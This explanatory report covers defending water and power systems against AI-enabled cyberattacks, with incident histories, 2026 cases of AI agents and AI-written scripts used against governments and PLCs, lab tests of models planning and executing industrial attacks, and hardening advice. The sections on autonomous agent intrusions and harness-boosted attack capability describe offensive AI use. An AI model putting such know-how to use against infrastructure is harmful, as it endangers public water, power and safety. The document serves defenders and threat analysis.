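# Protecting critical infrastructure from AI-enabled attack, and the case for giving defenders frontier AI models

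## What critical infrastructure is and why it is hard to secure

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would quickly endanger life, safety or the economy, such as power, water, health care, communications and transport. Computers run nearly all of it. Many of those computers are old, and their owners often have little money or staff for security. Attackers can now use AI to do part of the work of breaking in, but defenders can use the same AI to find and repair weaknesses first. This is the basis for the argument that the companies building the most capable models should give access to whoever runs essential services, including small waterworks.

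That argument depends on the difference between two kinds of AI model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models that exist at the time. Most frontier models run on their developers' own servers, so the developers can monitor how customers use them and cut customers off. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour) are public. Anyone can download, run and modify it, so its developer cannot monitor how it is used or withdraw it.

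US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety (Congressional Research Service, *Critical Infrastructure*). The responsible federal agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), counts sixteen sectors, from commercial facilities to dams and nuclear reactors. In an issue brief, Auburn (2025) argues that thirty years of broadening the term have made it less useful for deciding what to protect first. That seems fair, and a narrower test is how soon people would be hurt if a system failed, which puts power, water and hospitals near the top.

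### What depends on what

Electricity matters most because nearly everything else needs it. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards institute's manual on industrial control, gives an example of how a failure spreads. A grid operator loses the microwave radio link it uses to monitor and control its lines. This forces a large generator off the grid, a transmission substation loses power, and the imbalance between supply and demand spreads until it blacks out a wide area. Water treatment, sewage collection, refineries and pipelines that rely on the grid may then stop too.

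A hospital depends on several such chains. Its diesel generators need fuel, which arrives by road from depots that need electricity to pump it. It also needs water for dialysis and for sterilising instruments, which its generators can't supply. Some of these dependencies are circular, since many power stations need water for cooling, and grid operators need data networks, which need power. An attacker can therefore harm a hospital's patients without attacking the hospital itself, although ransomware groups also attack hospitals directly.

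### One control loop in a water plant

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that control physical processes, while information technology (IT) handles office work such as email, billing and records.

A waterworks, for example, has to keep its storage tank full. A sensor in the tank sends the water level to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and switches. The PLC compares the level with the set point the operators have chosen, say four metres. If the water is lower, the PLC starts the pump, and it stops the pump once the water reaches four metres. Control loops like this one run continuously, and according to NIST one cycle can take anywhere from milliseconds to minutes.

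All of this happens automatically. The operator monitors the level and the pump on a screen called the human-machine interface, and can use it to change the set point. In a larger system, one control room supervises many such sites over radio, telephone lines or satellite, an arrangement called supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA).

An intruder who takes control of the operator's screen can raise the set point until the tank overflows, or lower it until the taps run dry. Someone who can falsify what the screen displays may do more harm, because the operator may see a normal level and do nothing, or react to an emergency that does not exist. Neither attack involves stealing data, which most office security exists to prevent.

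### Why office security does not transfer

In an office, the first concerns are keeping data secret and correct. In a plant, according to NIST, safety overrides everything, and any security measure that impairs it is unacceptable. Integrity (commands and readings are genuine) and availability (the system keeps running) come next, and confidentiality comes last. An intruder gains little just from learning the level of a tank, but can leave a town without water by stopping the pump. These priorities affect even small decisions, such as whether to lock an account after several wrong passwords. That is sensible on a laptop, but it could get somebody killed if it kept an operator from shutting down a runaway process.

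Operational technology (OT) is also harder to secure because much of it is old. It commonly lasts 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, compared with three to five years for office equipment, because owners buy it for one process and have no reason to replace it while that process runs. Many older controllers lack the memory or computing power for encryption, event logs or even passwords, and some plants depend on operating systems that the vendor no longer supports. An owner who installs another company's security software without the equipment vendor's approval may lose that vendor's support, and often no other vendor can provide it.

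Securing infrastructure also involves repairing vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software, hardware or configuration that an attacker can use. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses one. The usual remedy for a vulnerability is a patch, a software change that removes the flaw. The vendor writes the patch, and the user has to install it. A vulnerability that has no fix yet is called a zero-day because defenders have had zero days to deal with it.

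The programmable logic controller (PLC) that runs a waterworks pump is harder to patch than an office laptop, which can install a patch and restart overnight. Restarting the PLC interrupts control of the pump, and a faulty patch could leave the pump running or stop it permanently. The flaw therefore stays unpatched while the vendor tests the patch, the operator tests it again, and both wait for an outage that the operator must schedule days or weeks ahead.

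A quarter of the OT security advisories that vendors issued in 2025 came with neither a patch nor any other mitigation, according to *Launched*, a summary of the annual review by Dragos, a company that sells OT monitoring and investigates industrial break-ins. But an unpatched PLC poses little risk as long as no attacker can reach it, and Dragos judged that only 3 percent of vulnerabilities called for immediate action. It thought 71 percent could wait for the next maintenance stop or for some compensating measure, and 27 percent were not worth fixing.

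For a long time, hardly any attacker could reach operational technology (OT) networks, because they were isolated and used their own hardware and protocols. The head of the research organisation MITRE describes them in *Protecting the Systems Behind Our Everyday* (2026) as "built for reliability, not cybersecurity". Vendors and operators later set up remote connections for diagnosis and repair, first over dial-up modems and then over wider networks, because sending an engineer to a distant pumping station is slow and expensive. Companies also joined plant networks to office networks because managers wanted production figures. Manufacturers replaced proprietary parts with cheap standard ones, whose weaknesses attackers already knew from office computing.

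In 73 percent of the incidents Dragos has ever responded to, intruders used stolen credentials for a virtual private network (an encrypted connection into a network from outside) or for a jump host (the one computer through which outsiders are supposed to pass). Dragos also found poor separation between office and plant networks in 81 percent of its assessments. These figures do not describe the average plant, because they come from organisations that hired Dragos, many of them after something had already gone wrong. They do suggest that attackers mostly get in through remote access set up for maintenance.

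### Three cases from before AI mattered

The first power cut publicly known to be caused by hackers happened in Ukraine on 23 December 2015, when intruders in the networks of three regional electricity distributors took control of operators' workstations and opened circuit breakers remotely. About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. A year later, malware that could send commands in the grid's own protocols blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. The United States has since charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks. The outages were short largely because crews could still drive to the substations and restore power by hand, which a more automated grid might not have allowed.

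The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline shows that an attacker can stop physical operations without reaching the control systems. The company's pipeline carries nearly half the fuel that the US East Coast uses. In May 2021, criminals used a stolen password to log in through a remote-access account that did not require a second proof of identity, and encrypted computers on the business side. Colonial shut the pipeline down itself because it could not tell how far the intruders had got. The pipeline was down for five days, filling stations across the Southeast ran out of fuel, and the company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. Dragos regularly sees a related pattern in which ransomware encrypts ordinary Windows servers that host SCADA software, and operators lose sight of equipment that still works. Companies often record these events as IT incidents, so counts of OT incidents are probably too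 low.

The third case involved no outage. Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state; China denies involvement. In February 2024, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI reported in *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure* that the group had entered the office networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, including some on Guam, where the United States has military bases. After obtaining administrators' passwords, the group did very little except study the network and return periodically for updated passwords. In one network, it probably copied the password database from three servers over four years. In another, it had moved into a control system and could have entered a second.

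The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical services in a crisis or war with the United States. They inferred this intent from the group's behaviour, and the inference is strong because a water utility holds few secrets that would justify years of spying.

### How persistent Volt Typhoon has been

The group is hard to find because it mostly avoids malicious software. Instead, it logs in with real accounts and uses the administrative tools already on its victims' machines, a practice known as living off the land. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the campaign from mid-2021, but by early 2024 CISA had seen signs of footholds at least five years old, meaning they began in 2019 or earlier.

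Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a small utility serving two towns in Massachusetts, has let outsiders describe how Volt Typhoon broke into its systems. The intruders were there from February 2023, and the utility noticed only that November, according to WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon's Breach* (2025). They had entered through a year-old firewall flaw, and MITRE's *Dark Reading* credits the separation of Littleton's networks with keeping them out of its OT. However, the case study by Dragos (2025), which was selling Littleton its monitoring system, lists the mixing of IT and OT traffic on one network among the utility's problems and places the intruders "close to" the OT, collecting data about it. Littleton expelled them and then redesigned its network.

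In July 2025 an NSA official said publicly that Volt Typhoon's effort had "really failed", but seven months later Dragos found that the group was still breaking into US utilities. Uren (2026) contrasted the two in *Is Claude Too Woke For War?*, a security newsletter. Much of this infrastructure is private and the government lacks the powers to order its owners to hunt for intruders, so Uren worried that few owners would spend money on a threat that officials had declared beaten. The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* quotes Rob Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, as saying that some compromised sites are ones "we will never find". Lee thought several of the largest electricity companies could find and remove the group, but that water utilities probably never would.

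Lee sells the remedy, so a second source is useful. In October 2026 Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen, described the network of hijacked routers and other devices that Volt Typhoon has used to hide its traffic since late 2023. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, reports that the group could assemble a new chain of devices in under two minutes. It used each chain for about four hours on average, then cleaned up. It relied on this method more after the FBI broke up an earlier network in early 2024. Because the chains keep changing, the police have no fixed network to seize.

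The laboratory has notified hundreds of victims, including water and energy organisations, and warns that this is not a full count. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, cites unnamed sources who say the victims also include Energy Department facilities. The count does not show how many power stations are under foreign control, because it also covers universities and IT firms, and an intruder in an office network would still have to get further to control equipment such as a pump. More worryingly, Dragos found that through 2025 the group went beyond taking office data and began to interact with devices connected to OT networks and steal sensor readings. It also copied alarm and configuration files and investigated what makes an industrial process stop.

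### Who attacks

States have the patience and money to break in years before they need the access. They also divide the labour. Dragos watched one group, which it calls SYLVANITE, force its way into utilities and hand the access to Volt Typhoon. Private firms take part too. The Justice Department (2026) and the FBI seized the domains of two Chinese hacking platforms aimed at US infrastructure, and according to court documents, the operators were employees of a company in Nanjing. States hold back mostly for fear of retaliation, and that restraint may disappear in a war.

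Criminals want to be paid quickly, so they target organisations where a stoppage is expensive and the defences are poor. They don't need to understand pumps or breakers, as the Colonial attack showed. Dragos counted 119 ransomware groups that hit 3,300 industrial organisations in 2025, up from 80 groups the year before. More than two-thirds of the victims were manufacturers, so utilities were a minority.

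Low-skilled individuals and activist groups lack a state's resources and a criminal's business sense. They can still cause significant disruption, as CSIS's *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats* observes of ideologically motivated hackers, and it takes little skill to attack a controller that accepts commands from anyone on the internet. The line between these attackers and more capable ones is not always clear. A group that Dragos calls BAUXITE began with activist-style defacements, but by 2025 it was deploying software built to destroy data. Lack of skill has been the main limit on the damage amateurs do, and in 2026 some attackers began using AI to make up for it.

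## AI-enabled attacks: what AI changes and what it does not

An AI-enabled attack is one in which AI does work that the attacker lacked the skill, time or staff to do. This includes an activist who can't program getting a model to write code that stops a pump, but not a state's hacking team having a chatbot correct the spelling of a fraudulent email, which the team could have done without AI.

AI can play three roles in an attack, each larger than the last. It can advise, for instance by explaining how an unfamiliar controller works, while a person carries out every step. It can write the tools, while a person decides where to use them and runs them. Or it can run the operation, while a person does little more than choose the target. In that case, an AI agent (a model connected to software that lets it take actions and respond to the results) breaks in and moves through the network.

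Real cases do not always fit one degree exactly. In a 2025 campaign known as GTG-1002, attackers used a frontier model to support reconnaissance, exploit writing, planning and data handling, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. Human operators still chose the targets, checked the results and made the key decisions. AI mostly saved time and staff for these operators, who were already skilled and could probably have broken into some of the same networks without it.

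It is often hard to tell whether attackers used AI. AI-written code can look like code written by people, so the best evidence comes from the attackers' own files or the records of the company whose model they used. The RAND study *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI developers and threat analysts build a shared database linking misuse of models to malicious activity. Such a database would miss attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers, so a lack of evidence of AI use doesn't prove that attackers didn't use it. However, several of the 2026 attacks were simple enough to carry out without AI.

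### The attacks of 2026

By March 2026, during hostilities between Iran and the United States and Israel, hackers affiliated with Iran were disrupting programmable logic controllers (PLCs) in American local governments, waterworks and energy companies. The FBI, CISA, the NSA and other US agencies published a warning on 7 April, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), and expanded it on 22 July. The attackers looked for controllers exposed to the internet and connected to them with the manufacturers' programming software. They altered the controllers' programs and falsified what operators saw on their screens. Some changes disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without anyone knowing. The agencies reported operational disruption and financial loss "in a few cases".

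The claim that AI played a part in this campaign is unsupported. None of the methods the agencies describe required AI, and Iranian hackers already knew how to do such work. In a similar campaign that began in November 2023, they compromised at least 75 devices. The agencies attribute that earlier campaign to CyberAv3ngers, the group that Dragos calls BAUXITE.

Between 26 and 28 July, several Minnesota towns told residents about problems at their waterworks, and one, Maple Plain, briefly declared a state of emergency (OPB, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, 2026). State officials said attackers had targeted more than 30 water systems (Stengle and Tucker, *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*, 2026). ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* also reports attacks on nine water systems in Michigan, and describes how Braham and Plymouth, in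 Minnesota, responded. Workers in Braham noticed that the well supplying the water tower was malfunctioning, isolated the affected system, restored a backup and had the plant running again in 90 minutes. No household lost its supply, because the tower usually holds enough water for two days. Plymouth found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, disconnected them from the mobile network and ran the equipment by hand.

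By the second half of August, attackers had hit operational technology (OT) in at least 12 states, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors*. They changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, so operators could no longer monitor or control them. The Hacker News (2026) reported a loss of water pressure at some utilities and some flooding. Utilities also issued boil-water notices and had to run equipment manually for long periods, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

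SecurityWeek nevertheless found no confirmed case of disruption to the water supply. The two accounts are compatible if "disruption" means the taps ran dry. Low pressure is still a health risk because it can let contaminated groundwater seep into the pipes, so officials tell people to boil their water. Officials found no evidence that drinking water had become unsafe, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*.

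US intelligence agencies judged that Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). There is no evidence that the attackers used AI against the water systems, as the Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS notes in *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026). Most victims were small community systems whose controllers were connected directly to the internet and had default or weak passwords. Attacking 30 utilities in three days takes more work than attacking one, but an ordinary script can repeat a task as simple as logging in and changing a password.

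Less is known about the British case. On 22 August the Telegraph reported that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a power plant in the UK for four days in July. The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026) reports that the government confirmed an incident at "a small-scale energy generator" and said the wider energy system had never been at risk. The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* notes that the government has not formally blamed anyone. The government also has not disclosed the type of plant or which devices the hackers reached. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Markus Mueller of the industrial security firm Nozomi Networks, who had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the British and American incidents.

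AI use is at most suspected in this case. *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks*, from the AI Safety Newsletter, lists the plant among the targets against which Iranian hackers are "suspected of using AI". The suspicion seems to rest largely on timing, because US agencies had warned about AI-generated attack code three days before the Telegraph's story. That warning named no country and did not concern the British plant.

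The evidence of AI use is much stronger for an intrusion in Taiwan in early July. Dream, a security company, found the attackers' entire workspace, an archive of roughly 1,400 files. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* describes a system built on two open-source agent platforms, which ran up to eight AI agents in parallel, each with its own target or technique. In 12 waves over about four days, the agents mapped 21 connected government systems, cracked 85 employee accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. On 13 August, Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack without blaming a particular state, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. A skilled human team could have done the same but would have needed more people or more time.

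What happened at the energy companies is less clear. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the intruders "moved into" at least seven of them. But Exploring ChatGPT, a newsletter that cites Dream's research directly, mentions only "reconnaissance toward" energy companies, which could mean the agents only probed them from outside. The safer conclusion is that the agents targeted the companies but have not been shown to have broken into any of them. None of these accounts mentions a power cut or damaged equipment.

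On 19 August, the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency (2026) warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that unnamed attackers were using AI-generated scripts against the widely used Siemens S7 controllers. The scripts could read and change a controller's program while disguised as legitimate monitoring software. The targets included factories, energy companies, waterworks and chemical plants. The agencies state the use of AI as fact but do not explain how they know. They believe the attackers are studying their targets and refining their tools for later disruption, and they report no damage so far.

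In this case AI wrote the tools. An experienced programmer could have written similar scripts from public information and free software, but the agencies say that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required". How much that mattered depends on who the attackers were. AI would have saved a state team some weeks, but it would have given amateurs an ability they lacked. The warning does not prove that AI played a part in the water attacks a few weeks earlier. Some press coverage connected the two because of the type of controller, but Minnesota officials had not publicly said which controllers the attackers used or how they got in.

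Dragos claims to have found the first documented AI-assisted attack on an OT environment, at a municipal water utility in Mexico. Dragos reports in *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* that an AI identified, assessed and targeted the utility's control systems on its own. The AI is not reported to have taken control of them, so this case too falls short of physical harm. By December, CISA had seen enough attacks of this general kind to publish a guide to defending against AI hacking frameworks, which are software that directs a model through a break-in. The incidents behind the guide affected federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations, according to Industrial Cyber Brief's *CISA warns AI hacking frameworks are speeding up attacks* (2026).

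### Laboratory tests

Real attackers rarely reveal their methods, so controlled tests are a better guide to what models can do. Frenos, a company that sells OT security, gave ten models information about potential targets and asked them to plan an attack on an industrial system by working out the steps needed to reach a particular objective. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts to construct a complete attack plan. Three of the ten models succeeded in about 90 percent of their attempts.

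The article attributes the alarming success rates to the world's most advanced models, yet three other models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 percent of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model did better, at 36.2 percent, while the best American one managed 5.2 percent. The three most successful models may belong to a newer generation, or some of the others may have scored badly because they refused to help. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check either explanation. The results support the claim that some models can plan such attacks reliably, but not that frontier models in general can. Frenos also did not carry out the plans on a real plant.

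Researchers at Forescout, another security company, went further by using a real controller. They already had a working exploit for one PLC and wanted to adapt it to a similar one with the same known flaw. They gave Claude, Anthropic's AI model, the old exploit, the new controller's internal software and access to the device itself. Claude and the researchers succeeded after eight hours and 32 minutes, at a cost of $535.74 in model fees. Jones (2026) notes in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* that water utilities use PLCs of this kind.

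The attack cost little, but Claude did not do it alone. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* reports that the researchers needed considerable expertise to steer it away from dead ends and false leads. Claude also started from a working exploit, which an amateur would first have to obtain. Paganini (2026) reports in *$536 and 8 Hours* that later in the project, AI-written code accidentally destroyed the controller. That might not matter to an attacker who only wants to stop a pump, but it would be a failure for one who wants to control the pump for months, because a dead controller alerts the operator and ends the attacker's access.

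In the summer of 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto used an open-weight model released in 2025 to develop a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. CBINEWS, which gives no success rates, reports that the worm identified known vulnerabilities and configuration mistakes as it spread and adapted its approach to them, whereas conventional worms carry a fixed set of exploits. The experiment took place on a simulated company network, so it is better evidence of how an intruder might spread through a utility's office computers than of what would happen to the utility's pumps. It also shows that an attacker does not need a frontier model to build such a worm.

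The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures whether they can carry out a whole attack. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks. One requires a 32-step attack on a company, the other a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Each doubling of the computing power a model could use during an attempt added about the same amount of progress. AISI saw no sign of this levelling off, so an attacker who can pay for more computing power can get further with the same model.

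Newer models have improved on these results. The trade site Tech Jacks Solutions reported that one had completed the industrial attack by May 2026. In July AISI estimated that the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind the frontier on its cyber tests, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. If the gap stays this small, attackers will be able to download models with most new hacking abilities within about half a year of those abilities appearing in a commercial model.

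Booz Allen, a US consulting firm that also sells cybersecurity services, tested AI models in eight scenarios in its isolated OT laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reported in October that the models had met every objective. From a foothold at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They navigated unfamiliar systems, adapted when blocked and moved physical equipment within minutes. This goes well beyond planning, but moving equipment in a laboratory is easier than damaging a working plant, where staff may notice and intervene.

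Booz Allen also ranked 18 models by hacking ability, but the gaps between them could shrink when a model was given better software. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th and scored 13, which was 67 points below Mythos, a more powerful Anthropic model. It rivalled Mythos when the firm paired it with a harness (software that connects a model to hacking tools and keeps it on task), according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Frenos used a fairly simple harness in its test, and its co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that a better one could have given the models more of an edge. The low scores in the Frenos test may therefore understate what a well-equipped attacker could achieve with the same models.

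### How much specialist knowledge still protects

Industrial systems used to have some protection because few hackers understood them. Mueller told Sabin that attackers might once have had to obtain a controller or study technical manuals before they could target it. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, thinks this protection is disappearing. According to CBINEWS, he expects groups just below the best state hackers to gain abilities that only those states used to have, because an AI agent can learn the system for them.

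Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, worries more about models already on the market than about frontier models. He said the water attackers had used controller flaws that people had known about for years but hadn't fixed because they were minor and hard to exploit. If AI makes such flaws easy to exploit, owners will have to reconsider which repairs can wait. Dragos's judgement that most OT vulnerabilities can wait or need no repair may then look too relaxed, at least for equipment that an intruder can reach.

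Less alarmed observers point out that having a plan or a script is far from causing lasting physical damage. The security company Kaspersky reviewed roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026, most of them ordinary phishing, back doors and ransomware. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) concludes from the review that, in the few attacks that reached machinery, the outcome depended on whether the intruder understood it well enough to break it. An intruder at an Israeli food producer had that knowledge, and destroyed a refrigeration system's compressors by misusing the system's valves. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system, partly because the replacement compressors did not match the originals.

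Kaspersky's evidence is reassuring only as long as few attackers understand the systems they break into, and models are good at explaining technical material. A model can explain how refrigeration works in general, and the Booz Allen test suggests that agents can also learn an unfamiliar system as they go. It is harder to know how a particular plant behaves, including which safeguards are mechanical and out of a hacker's reach. The hackers in the April warning copied the controllers' program files, which contain some of that knowledge, before altering them. A model could probably explain much of such a file to someone who could not read it, but they would not learn from the file that Braham had two days of water in its tower or a backup it could restore in 90 minutes.

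So far, no publicly known attack has both involved confirmed use of AI and caused physical damage. In Taiwan the AI agents took data, and the attackers with the AI-written scripts were still preparing. The water attacks disrupted services but probably didn't need AI. This could change quickly, since the Booz Allen and AISI results are recent and models keep improving. For now, AI mainly lets more people attempt attacks and handle more targets at once.

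That raises the risk for small utilities in particular. A utility that no skilled attacker would have bothered with may still be worth attacking with an agent, because the agent costs so little to run. But AI has not changed how attackers get in. The scripts in the August warning relied on controllers that were open to the internet, default passwords and flaws that were already public. Taking a controller off the internet blocks that route whether a person or a model wrote the script.

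## Hardening: keeping attackers out and limiting the damage

Hardening a system means making it harder to break into or limiting the damage an intruder can do. The measures below are listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Owners usually need several, because each leaves some way in.

An imaginary small town can serve as an example. Its waterworks has one well, one pump, one storage tank and one PLC. The contractor who installed the PLC ten years ago connected it to a mobile modem so the firm's engineers could fix faults without a two-hour drive. The modem has a public internet address, and the PLC still has its factory password. The two operators who run the plant don't know about the address, and the town has no security staff.

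The NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA wrote in their August warning about Siemens controllers that owners who rely on outside contractors may not realise their systems are exposed. The Maryland Rural Water Association's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and EPA Issue Urgent Advisory on Active Siemens PLC* urged rural waterworks in this position to act at once and pass the warning on to their contractors.

### Taking controllers off the internet

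The town first has to find out what it owns. It can ask the contractor for a list of every controller, modem and remote connection, then look up its internet addresses in the public scanning services that index online devices. Attackers use the same services. Any system that shows up there is "highly likely to be found and targeted", according to *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in January 2026 with agencies from the United States, Canada, Australia and three other countries.

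The simplest remedy is to unplug the modem. That costs nothing up front, but the contractor has to drive out for every fault. To keep remote support, the town can use a brokered connection, which the NCSC recommends. The contractor logs in to a gateway, a separate and well-maintained computer, and the gateway relays the session to the PLC. The plant's side starts every connection between the plant and the gateway, so its network does not have to accept any from outside.

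The town can also keep remote access off except when somebody needs it. If the contractor works on the PLC for two hours a month, the connection is off more than 99 percent of the time.

This change would probably have protected most of the small waterworks that attackers hit in the summer of 2026, since their controllers were connected directly to the internet. It doesn't stop an intruder who gets in through the town's office computers or the contractor's network. It also fails if the town overlooks a connection. The NCSC gives the example of an unsecured radio link that appears on no network diagram.

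### Making logins harder to steal

Changing the factory password takes minutes. Many PLCs also have a setting that requires a password to change their program, and the US agencies advise owners to turn it on.

Remote logins need more than a password, because attackers often steal passwords, as they did at Colonial Pipeline. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. An attacker can still trick an employee into typing the code into a fake login page. The NCSC therefore recommends phishing-resistant MFA, for instance a hardware key that works only on the genuine site.

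The gateway in front of an old PLC can support MFA even when the PLC itself can't. Where MFA is impossible even at the gateway, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) suggests accepting connections only from a list of approved addresses. This is weaker than MFA, because an intruder who controls a contractor's computer can connect from the contractor's approved address.

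The town should also give each of the contractor's engineers a separate account with access only to the PLC. It can then see who did what, and close an account when an engineer leaves. None of this helps if the gateway has a flaw that lets an attacker skip the login. Volt Typhoon entered the Littleton utility through an unpatched firewall, so the town should promptly patch any device at the edge of its network.

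### Separating office and control networks

In a flat network, every computer can reach every other. If the town's billing computer shares a flat network with the PLC, an employee who opens a malicious email attachment may give an attacker a route to the pump. The contractor's remote login poses a similar risk, because it is meant for one machine but can reach all of them.

Segmentation divides the network into zones separated by a firewall, which blocks every connection the owner has not listed. Larger operators also put a buffer zone between the office and plant networks. The plant copies its production figures to a server in the buffer zone, where managers read them, so no office computer needs to contact a controller. The NCSC also describes a finer version, in which a sensor may connect to its own controller but to no other device in the same zone.

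Segmentation mostly limits damage. An intruder in the office network can still encrypt the billing records, but has to get through another barrier to reach the pump. The weak point is whatever the firewall lets through. If an operator's office laptop is allowed to send commands to the PLC, anyone who takes over the laptop can send them too. Some firewalls partly fix this by reading industrial commands, allowing requests to see the tank level and blocking requests to change it. For the town, a separate network for the plant and one well-configured firewall would be enough.

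### One-way data links

A firewall is software that someone can misconfigure or break into. A data diode is a hardware device that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. A typical design has a light source on the plant's side of an optical fibre and only a receiver on the office side, so no signal can come back. Managers can watch the tank level, but an attacker on the office side can't send the PLC anything over that link.

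A data diode guarantees only the direction in which data flows. If it points into the plant, for example to deliver software updates, it will let malicious files in too. Some owners install two diodes, one in each direction, to restore two-way traffic, but the NCSC advises against this. A diode also doesn't protect against an infected laptop that an engineer plugs in on site.

An outward diode rules out remote repair over the same link, so it suits a power station with engineers on site better than a town whose engineer lives two hours away. The town would do better to spend the money on its gateway.

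### Monitoring

An intruder with a genuine password looks like an employee, which is how Volt Typhoon stayed hidden for years. The main way to catch such an intruder is monitoring. Software records which devices communicate, when, and with what commands, and raises an alert when the pattern changes. This works better in a plant than in an office because a plant's network traffic is more repetitive. The same PLC reads the same sensor all day, so a request for the PLC's program from a new computer stands out.

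The US agencies list signs worth an alert, including changes outside maintenance hours and changes that match no work order. The NCSC notes that staff may switch off some alerts during planned maintenance to avoid false alarms, and an attacker can hide in that period unless somebody checks that the work was real.

The NCSC calls monitoring the "last line of defence", but it is only as useful as the response to its alerts. The town has nobody to read alerts at night. It could start with one rule, which needs no AI, that messages the operator on duty whenever anyone changes the PLC's program. A large utility with thousands of alerts a day has more use for AI to sort them, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Frontier artificial intelligence* recommends AI-based defences on the grounds that they can keep pace with AI-enabled attacks.

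### Patching, and what to do without a patch

Because a faulty patch can stop a pump, OT owners follow a fixed procedure when patching. They note which software version each controller runs and check whether the manufacturer has published a fix. They save a copy of the working program, try the patch on a spare controller, and install it during a planned outage. Afterwards they compare the controller's program with the saved copy to make sure nothing else changed.

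The town has no spare PLC, so it depends on the contractor for testing. It should ask for this in writing, because a contractor with fifty customers may otherwise do its testing on the first customer's equipment.

If the manufacturer no longer supports the PLC and won't patch it, the town can use compensating measures, which leave the flaw in place but make it harder to reach. It can put the PLC on its own small network segment, place a modern device in front of it to inspect traffic, allow only the connections the plant needs, and log those connections. The NCSC treats such measures as temporary and wants owners to set a date for replacing the equipment. It also warns against using obsolete equipment to enforce security, which rules out protecting the old PLC with a ten-year-old firewall.

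### Whether frontier AI changes the official advice

Several governments published advice on frontier AI in 2026, after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find and exploit flaws that had survived decades of human review. Most of it repeats older advice to reduce exposure, segment networks, use multi-factor authentication and monitor. For example, ASD's ACSC (2026), Australia's national cyber security centre, tells organisations to "continue to focus on good security practices".

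The main new demand is speed. ASD's ACSC wants organisations to patch every day and to consider installing all patches regardless of severity, because attackers can chain several minor flaws into a serious attack. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and ASD's ACSC both suggest that organisations accept more risk when testing patches, and the Canadian Centre explicitly recommends shorter tests. It also expects that many infrastructure operators will have to run in a "compromised or disconnected state", possibly for long periods, though this is more about resilience than hardening.

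Shortening the testing of updates is risky for a pump controller, but neither agency exempts pump controllers from that advice. The NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA published their warning four months after the Australian advice, in response to attackers who were already using AI. They still told owners to test every update in a development environment first. They also told owners to install critical patches as soon as possible, but a utility with no test equipment would struggle to do both.

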